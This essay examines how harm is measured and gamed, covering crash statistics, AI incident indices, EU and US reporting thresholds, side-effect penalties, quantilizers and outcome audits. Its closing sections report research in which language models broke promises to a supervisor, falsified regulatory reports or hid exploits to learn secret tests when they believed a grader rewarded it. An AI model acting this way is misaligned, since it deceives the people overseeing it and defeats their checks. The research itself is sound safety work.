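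When Waymo compares its crash figures with police records, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If one of its taxis braked suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the collision would not be counted. Waymo excludes these crashes because police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash either, so including them would make its figures look unfairly bad. The same rule would be dangerous in a training objective, because a system rewarded for this figure could learn to avoid being hit while causing accidents around it.

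The denominator is also a weak point, because extra miles on quiet streets would lower the number of crashes per mile without making any journey safer. Waymo largely removes this advantage by adjusting the figures for human drivers to match the parts of each city where its cars drive, and it also excludes freeways from those figures. Analysts have raised the further limit that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore provide little evidence of how the same software would perform elsewhere, and a company that chose only easy roads could look safer than one that accepted difficult ones.

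### Ranking the harms in incident records

Several organizations keep public records of accidents and abuses involving AI. The records include injuries, fraud, discrimination and fake videos, so people need a way to compare these harms to decide which deserve attention first.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that requires only a ranking, on the grounds that people can agree that one harm is worse than another without agreeing by how much. The paper uses 816 annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository. Each annotation names a type of harm, such as physical or financial, and a group that suffered it. The paper then ranks nine groups, from artists and content creators at 1, through workers at 5 and users at 6, to the general public at 9. A type of harm scores higher if its victims tend to be in higher-numbered groups.

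Their formula measures the area under a curve, but it reduces to something simpler:

score = (average rank of the victims' groups − 0.5) / 9

Political and economic harm came top with 0.85. Physical harm scored 0.73 and financial harm 0.51.

These scores do not measure how badly anyone was hurt. If an AI system killed only workers, its physical harm would score (5 − 0.5)/9 = 0.50. If another system mildly annoyed only the general public, that harm would score 0.94. The scores also don't reflect the number of incidents, so one death and a thousand deaths get the same score. An optimizer could lower the score by hurting more people. Ten incidents that harm the general public score 0.94, and adding ten that harm artists lowers the average to 0.50.

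Averaging the ranks also assigns numerical weights, since it treats every step between neighbouring groups as equally large, and nobody has argued for those weights. Vei and colleagues describe their order as illustrative and invite users to supply their own. When they swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, the types of harm stayed in nearly the same order, so small disagreements about the ranking matter little. Larger disagreements matter a great deal, because the score for physical harm can be anything from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on how someone orders the nine groups.

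*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which had 1,498 incidents in June 2026. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm, with separate ratings for harm that was direct, indirect or inferred from the description. The paper applies the earlier formula to these severity ratings instead of the victims' groups, so the formula measures average severity. It also combines the direct, indirect and inferred ratings into an index. The two methods rank the types of harm in almost opposite orders.

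| Type of harm | Score for direct severity | Average direct rating this implies | Combined concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

The index produces this result because it measures concentration, meaning how unevenly incidents are spread across the five positive severity levels. Environmental harm ranks highest because nearly all its incidents have the same rating, 1, which is the lowest of the five. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had a rating of 1, and also if every incident had a rating of 5, because the calculation doesn't account for which level is worst.

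An optimizer could reduce this index by making incidents more severe. If every incident starts with a rating of 1 and half then become catastrophes rated 5, the index falls from 0.462 to 0.346 because the counts are more even. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity, more victims or greater importance to society, but they suggest that the index may help identify harms that deserve a closer look. It is hard to see how from these figures, since the harm ranked first has the lowest ratings.

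The average ratings are easier to interpret, but they hide rare disasters. Every incident has a rating for every type of harm, and most incidents in the database injured nobody, so physical harm has a low average even if a few incidents were deadly. The average would fall further if volunteers recorded more trivial incidents. For financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents had a direct rating of 1 and ten had a rating of 5. Those ten probably matter more than the average does. A table showing the number of incidents at each rating level for each type of harm would be more useful for setting priorities than either index.

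### Thresholds in the law

AI laws also contain harm measures, because they have to define which accidents a company must report. The European Union's AI Act calls these "serious incidents", while California and New York use the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The wording of the European definition below comes from the law firm DLA Piper (2025), and the deadlines come from *Article 73* of the Act. The American columns follow AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

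| | EU: serious incident | California SB 53: catastrophic risk | New York RAISE Act: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | One | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Same as California |
| Injuries | Serious harm to one person's health | Counted together with deaths | Same as California |
| Property | "Serious harm", with no figure | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, ignoring any fall in the value of shares |
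| Other harm | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to the environment | None | None |
| Must it be a single incident? | Each incident counts separately | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days | 72 hours |

The laws cover different systems. Article 73 applies to AI that the EU classes as high-risk. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The two American laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and only harm that comes from one of three kinds of conduct: giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,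 or evading human control.

An earlier version of New York's law had a higher threshold, requiring death or serious injury to at least 100 people, according to the National Law Review. The amendments that brought it into line with California became law on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

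Both American laws treat a serious injury as equal to a death. Their thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion also imply a value of $20 million per person. That is close to the US Department of Transportation's value for a death, but by the same department's figures, 51 grade 3 injuries are worth only $76 million, less than a tenth of the property threshold. This error is fairly harmless in a reporting rule, because it leads companies to report some incidents that are less grave than others on the list. If the same measure were used as an objective to minimise, it would have the same fault as Britain's combined count of people killed or seriously injured.

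Requiring the harm to come from a single incident leaves a bigger gap. An AI system that killed 50 people in each of ten separate incidents would never reach the threshold, while one that seriously injured 51 people at once would. Neither American text defines a single incident or a serious injury. If a faulty update led to six deaths at each of ten hospitals, a company could argue that these were ten separate incidents.

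The threshold is least suited to harm spread across many separate cases. The omissions that NOHARM detects would hurt patients one at a time, in different towns, and often nobody would trace the injury to missing advice. The European definition is better here because a single death meets it, and it covers harm that a system causes indirectly. It is also vaguer, and DLA Piper reports broad criticism from industry that many of its terms are undefined or only loosely described. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* introduces draft guidance meant to clarify them.

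The American laws partly close the gap with a second set of triggers. A company must also report an incident if it loses control of a model, or if someone steals or tampers with one, and the result is a death or any bodily injury, even a bruise. Deception by a model can be reportable even if nobody gets hurt, if it happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These triggers depend on how the harm happened, so a company cannot avoid them by keeping the number of victims below 51.

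The timing rules give companies a reason not to look for incidents. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. New York's rule is harder to evade, but a company can still delay the start by not collecting the facts.

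California's law also requires a yearly review of whether its definitions of the models and companies it covers are out of date. The required review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's regulator must publish an annual report from 2028 and can use it to recommend changes to any part of the state's law.

### Severe harm in a safety case

Companies set their own thresholds when they argue that a model is safe to use. Google DeepMind's safety case for one of its models did not define severe harm, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found a description in another of the company's papers, which referred to incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The company's paper left the exact threshold for society, rather than Google DeepMind, to decide.

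A claim that a model cannot cause severe harm has no definite meaning until someone defines severe harm. The company had some reason to be reluctant to do so, since it has no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable. But the reviewers thought that, without a consensus in society, it had to state what scale of harm its argument covered. So that they could continue, they supplied a definition: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based it on New York's law and on categories that the British government's security advisers use.

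Suppose an AI system caused all of Plan B's casualties, 10 deaths and 300 lost legs, and every definition covered that kind of system and conduct. Whether the toll counted would depend on the definition and on how the casualties were distributed.

| Definition | All in one incident | In 310 separate crashes |
|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | Counts | Every crash counts |
| California and New York, catastrophic risk | Counts | Does not count |
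| The reviewers' severe harm | Does not count | Does not count |
| Google DeepMind's description | Unclear | Does not count |

The last entry follows from an example in the company's own paper, in which a self-driving car crash would not be a severe harm because fatal crashes happen regularly with human drivers. The paper applies the same reasoning to any harm that happens regularly. This keeps attention on new kinds of disaster, which the safety case was about. As a general rule for measuring harm, it would be perverse, because an injury that an AI system caused often enough would stop counting as severe.

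## Guarding against harms nobody listed

Even a long list of severity categories can leave out some harms. A traffic system might send lorries past bedrooms all night or favour a road surface whose dust damages lungs, and people who think mostly about crashes would probably list neither. Several proposals try to limit such harms without naming them in advance.

### Changing nothing else

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an optimizer drives omitted attributes to their minimum. Their Proposition 2, which follows from a one-line substitution, is more hopeful. Suppose the measure scores the listed attributes exactly as true utility would if everything else kept its starting value. If the system moves only to states where everything else does keep that value, its score equals true utility, so every gain in the score is a real gain.

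A deaths-only system that starts from Plan A would have to keep the number of lost legs at 100. Only Plan A does that among the 26 traffic plans, so the system would keep it, though it could adopt a new plan with 15 deaths and 100 lost legs. The rule also forbids some improvements. If one death is as bad as ten lost legs, moving from 25 deaths and 75 lost legs to Plan A would be one of them.

The greater difficulty, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede, is that designers can't tell a system to hold constant an attribute nobody has thought of. The practical substitute is a general penalty for changing the world.

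### Penalties for side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state

The number β sets how much side effects count. With a suitable β, saving a few steps does not justify breaking a vase, but making an omelette does justify breaking eggs. Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to possible states of the world:

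deviation = average over all states *x* of max(0, *R*(baseline, *x*) − *R*(current, *x*))

In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the system can still get to state *x* and 0 if it cannot.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look instead at how well the system could pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, subtracts

λ × (sum of |*Qᵢ*(action) − *Qᵢ*(doing nothing)|) / (sum of *Qᵢ*(doing nothing))

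where *Qᵢ* is the most the system could achieve on goal *i* from then on, and λ plays the same role as β. The goals can be random. In one of their tests, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

A robot can be at the door or the window of a room, and a vase in the room is either intact or broken, so there are four possible states. The robot has to get from the door to the window, and the vase stands on the shortest path.

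| Route | States still reachable | Relative reachability | Attainable utility (before λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the vase | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Through the vase | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | about 0.17 |

The last column assumes that each random goal gives every state a value between 0 and 1, and that a patient robot goes to the best state it can reach and stays there. The best of four random values averages 0.8 and the best of two averages 0.67, a drop of 17%. Both formulas favour the detour even though neither has a term for vases.

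The choice of baseline matters as much here as in defining harm. If the baseline is the starting state, the system has an incentive to stop changes it did not cause. In a simulated restaurant, a system with this baseline took sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the system never acted, it has an incentive to undo the good it has done. In another simulation, a system with this baseline earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put it back on the belt. A medical system with this flaw might earn its reward for saving a patient and then let the patient die.

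Both papers therefore recommend comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this can fail too. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an action isn't penalized for damage that the crash would also have caused.

Turner and colleagues tried their method in five small grid worlds. In one, an ordinary learning system walked into a person who was pacing across its path, while a system with the penalty avoided the person. The full method passed all five tests and relative reachability passed three, though Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. Too large a penalty makes the system useless. When λ, the penalty's weight, was above 1, the system never finished its task, because finishing ended the simulation and with it the ability to pursue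 any other goal.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But someone presumably has to recognise those outcomes to count them, and recognising an unlisted harm was the original difficulty.

### Would a penalty register a maiming?

In the grid world with the pacing person, contact removed the person from the grid, which is a large change in such a small world. If the person had instead limped away injured, and the simulation recorded only where people were, the penalty might have been close to zero. A traffic system that tracks only vehicles, queues and signals would miss injuries for the same reason.

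Suppose instead that the system's model of the city does record injuries, and that each resident has both legs, has lost one or is dead. All three conditions remain possible for someone with both legs, two for someone who has lost a leg, and one for someone who has died. If every combination of residents' conditions is a possible state, the first lost leg puts a third of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.33. The eleventh lost leg adds less than 0.01 to the penalty. Plans A and B both put nearly every state out of reach, so their penalties differ by less than a trillionth, which would give a system almost no reason to prefer 100 lost legs to 300.

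The formula also penalizes losing access to bad states. For example, it would penalize a barrier that permanently prevented head-on crashes, because the system could no longer reach the states in which those crashes happen. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value. This would help, but someone would then have to decide how much a state with an extra amputee is worth, which reintroduces the exchange rate.

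Random goals do no better in a large world. If an injury put one-third of a world's million states out of reach, the highest value still attainable on a random goal would fall by about one part in two million. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few relevant goals would work better than many random ones. For example, a city could include the goal of helping residents walk to work. That would detect broken hips and crushed feet as well as lost legs, even if nobody had listed them, but it would miss a lost eye. It would also measure harm only by the change in the system's ability to serve the goal, which one amputee among a million residents would barely affect.

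These penalties are therefore better suited to preventing large, irreversible disruptions than to protecting individuals. For example, they might stop a traffic system from demolishing a bridge.

### Revising the measure in use

A city can also correct its measure as problems appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this by letting people watch the world and, at regular intervals, either replace the measure or switch the system off. Without further assumptions, this doesn't help, because the system might do enormous unlisted damage for a tiny gain on the measure before anyone could react. The safest choice is therefore to switch it off at once.

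They then assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices unlisted attributes only when it uses the freed resources for listed ones. They prove in Theorem 3 that if the listed attributes are those with the highest sensitivity (the utility gained per unit of budget), any sufficiently small improvement in the score is a real improvement. People can repeat such steps by updating the list, provided that the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast they react and does not interfere with their ability to correct it.

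Combining revision with the rule against changing anything else gives a stronger result. If people always list the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the rest constant, the process converges to the best possible state. This requires some conditions on the shapes of the utility and budget functions, which their content recommender meets. Suppose it starts like this, with the squares of its four attributes again limited to a sum of 100:

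| | Advertising revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| After one revision | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Revenue is the most sensitive attribute because it is the lowest, and well-being is the least sensitive. A system that maximizes the sum of these two, while holding the other attributes fixed, moves both to 5 and reaches the optimum in one round. Rewarding revenue alone, with nothing fixed, would raise revenue to 10 and reduce every other attribute to zero.

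Neth objects that this requires measurements nobody could make. Designers use proxies because some attributes, such as community well-being, are hard or impossible to measure. But to choose the right pair at each step, they would need to know the sensitivity of every attribute, and therefore the true utility function. They would also have to hold constant things they cannot observe.

This is a convincing objection to using the theorem as a step-by-step method, but it matters less for harms that are merely expensive to measure. A city may be unable to assess every resident's health before each change to signal timing, but it could afford a thorough survey once a year and revise its weights afterwards. The system would then have to change the roads slowly enough for yearly surveys to track the effects.

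### Stopping early

Neth prefers a less demanding strategy. The city optimizes the best proxy it has, stops when things get worse overall, and then tries to construct a better proxy. To do this, it needs to track only whether things are getting better or worse overall.

It can be hard to tell even whether harm rose or fell. In the earlier example of a measure set at 25 legs per death, going past Plan A raised true harm by the equivalent of 49 lost legs. But if the casualties are independent accidents, the difference between two years' totals typically varies by about 60 through chance alone, so one year of figures could easily fail to show any of the increase. Neth adds that damage may appear late and may have other causes, such as a natural disaster.

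*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes from the same uncertainty that general-purpose AI needs a predetermined limit on optimization. The argument supports having a limit but does not establish where it should be.

### Choosing at random from the better options

A quantilizer has such a limit built in. It ranks the options that people would ordinarily consider, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* and picks one at random. Jessica Taylor of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, proposed the idea. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

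Suppose engineers would ordinarily consider 10,000 timing plans, with expected deaths spread evenly from 10 to 30. The plan with the fewest expected deaths happens to have a hidden flaw that would maim 1,000 people, and the measure does not count those injuries.

| How the city chooses | Expected deaths | Expected unlisted maimings |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary plan at random | 20 | 0.1 |
| Random plan from the best 50% | 15 | 0.2 |
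| Random plan from the best 10% | 11 | 1 |
| Random plan from the best 1% | 10.1 | 10 |
| The best-scoring plan | 10 | 1,000 |

Drawing from the best 10% reduces performance only slightly here. It leads to one more death than maximizing does, but 999 fewer expected maimings. Narrowing the choice to the best 1% prevents 0.9 deaths but adds nine maimings.

A quantilizer limits unlisted harm because it picks any option at most 1/*q* times as often as someone choosing an ordinary option at random. Its expected unlisted harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the ordinary average. If ordinary plans maim an average of 100 people a year in some uncounted way, drawing from the best 10% guarantees only that the expected number will not exceed 1,000. The bound weakens when a city applies the rule to one decision after another. Ten separate draws from the best 10% could make a harmful combination ten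 billion times as likely, so the city should draw whole plans instead of individual signal settings.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also fails if unlisted effects can be good without limit. Huge benefits may then cancel out disasters, so that ordinary options look harmless on average even though the top-scoring fraction might contain only the disasters.

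Carey tested quantilizers that imitated the best-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. The quantilizers did better than a pure optimizer in all three, but clearly better than plain imitation in only one. In a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The tests were small and the imitators imperfect, but the results suggest that it is easier to do better than a pure optimizer than to improve on ordinary human behaviour.

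*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its source of ordinary options to the extent that it is more powerful. That is correct, but danger and benefit need not grow at the same rate. In the table, narrowing the choice from the best 50% to the best 10% prevents four deaths and adds 0.8 maimings. The right fraction to choose from depends on how often ordinary options hide a disaster, which a city would have to guess. A quantilizer also takes a lot of computation, since finding one option in the best 1% requires generating about 100.

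### Reading the objective as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the stated objective as evidence of what its designers meant, whereas the methods described so far accept it as what the system should pursue. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the system considers other objectives that are consistent with the stated one in the setting where the designers developed it. When those objectives conflict in an unfamiliar setting, the system can act cautiously.

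Suppose a city developed its deaths-only measure in a simulator where nobody ever lost a leg. Every weight for a lost leg fits that measure equally well, because the weight never made a difference. When the system later finds a plan that prevents ten deaths but adds 200 lost legs, it has no evidence that the designers were indifferent to lost legs. If it seriously considers high weights, it will keep Plan A or ask someone.

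Krakovna and colleagues mainly object that the method assumes the stated objective is correct in the original setting. If people did lose legs in the simulator and the designers forgot to count them, the system would treat the omission as a deliberate weight of zero. The method therefore helps with harms the designers never encountered, but not with harms they overlooked. The system must also be able to represent a harm before it can be uncertain about how much weight that harm should have.

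### Audits with outcomes kept out of the objective

A city can check a system against outcomes that play no part in its score. Disability one year after a crash is a good choice because it reflects many kinds of injury, including ones nobody listed. Suppose 10,000 people are hurt on the roads each year, of whom 1% lose a leg under Plan A and 3% under Plan B. If auditors follow a random 500 of them, they should find about five amputees under Plan A and 15 under Plan B. If they investigate whenever they find ten or more, they would raise a false alarm in about 3% of years under Plan A and detect the extra amputations in about 93% of years under Plan B.

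A disability questionnaire can still miss harms outside its categories, so auditors should also ask injured people, bereaved families and other residents what has changed in their lives. Someone who no longer dares to cycle, or whose child cannot sleep because of the lorries, can then report a harm that no form lists. These reports are hard to add up, and people with complaints may be more likely to answer, so the reports are more useful for finding missing categories than for setting weights. The main drawback of any outcome audit is that it finds harm only after people have suffered it.

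An audit loses much of its value once developers train on it. If the city adds disability at one year to the system's reward, disability at one year becomes another listed category, and the reward then favors injuries that get worse in the thirteenth month. Developers can also weaken an audit by using it to choose among systems. A system that follows Plan B passes the check described above about 7% of the time. If developers try 20 such systems and keep any that passes, the chance that at least one gets through is about 77%, assuming that each faces a fresh sample. The city should therefore change some of the audited outcomes regularly, and should investigate the cause of any failure instead of adjusting the system until it passes.

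### Models that learn what the grader rewards

An audit is even weaker if a system behaves well because it expects someone to check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether language models do this. A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader (the process that scores its answers) look identical whenever the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the developer's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

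They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Share of promises broken | Copy told that the grader rewards finishing | Copy told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
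| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading the documents as after, but reading them made its honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a blog post by the same team (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports the same pattern in a test where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

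The method seems to measure what it should. When the researchers trained models to please users, graders or the developer's leadership, the method identified the right target on a set of short programming tasks. On a question of coding style, a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. However, most of the tests involve programming, and the o3 versions had not had the safety training given to released models. The results show that capability training can produce this tendency, but not how common it is in the products people use.

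More recent models show signs of it. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Such awareness does not prove that a model will exploit a gap.

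*HarvestBench* (2026) examines a harm outside the assigned goal by showing a model an animal in its path and the price of sparing it. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. The models were evidently willing to give up less to spare a wild animal than a farm animal.

If a city puts a language model in charge of its traffic, a gap in the harm measure may therefore be more dangerous when the model can work out where the gap is. Auditors could check for this by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method. They could teach one copy of the model that the city follows up every injured person for a year, and another that it counts only deaths. If the second copy chose plans with more amputations, the auditors would have reason to think that the first avoided amputations because it expected the city to count them.
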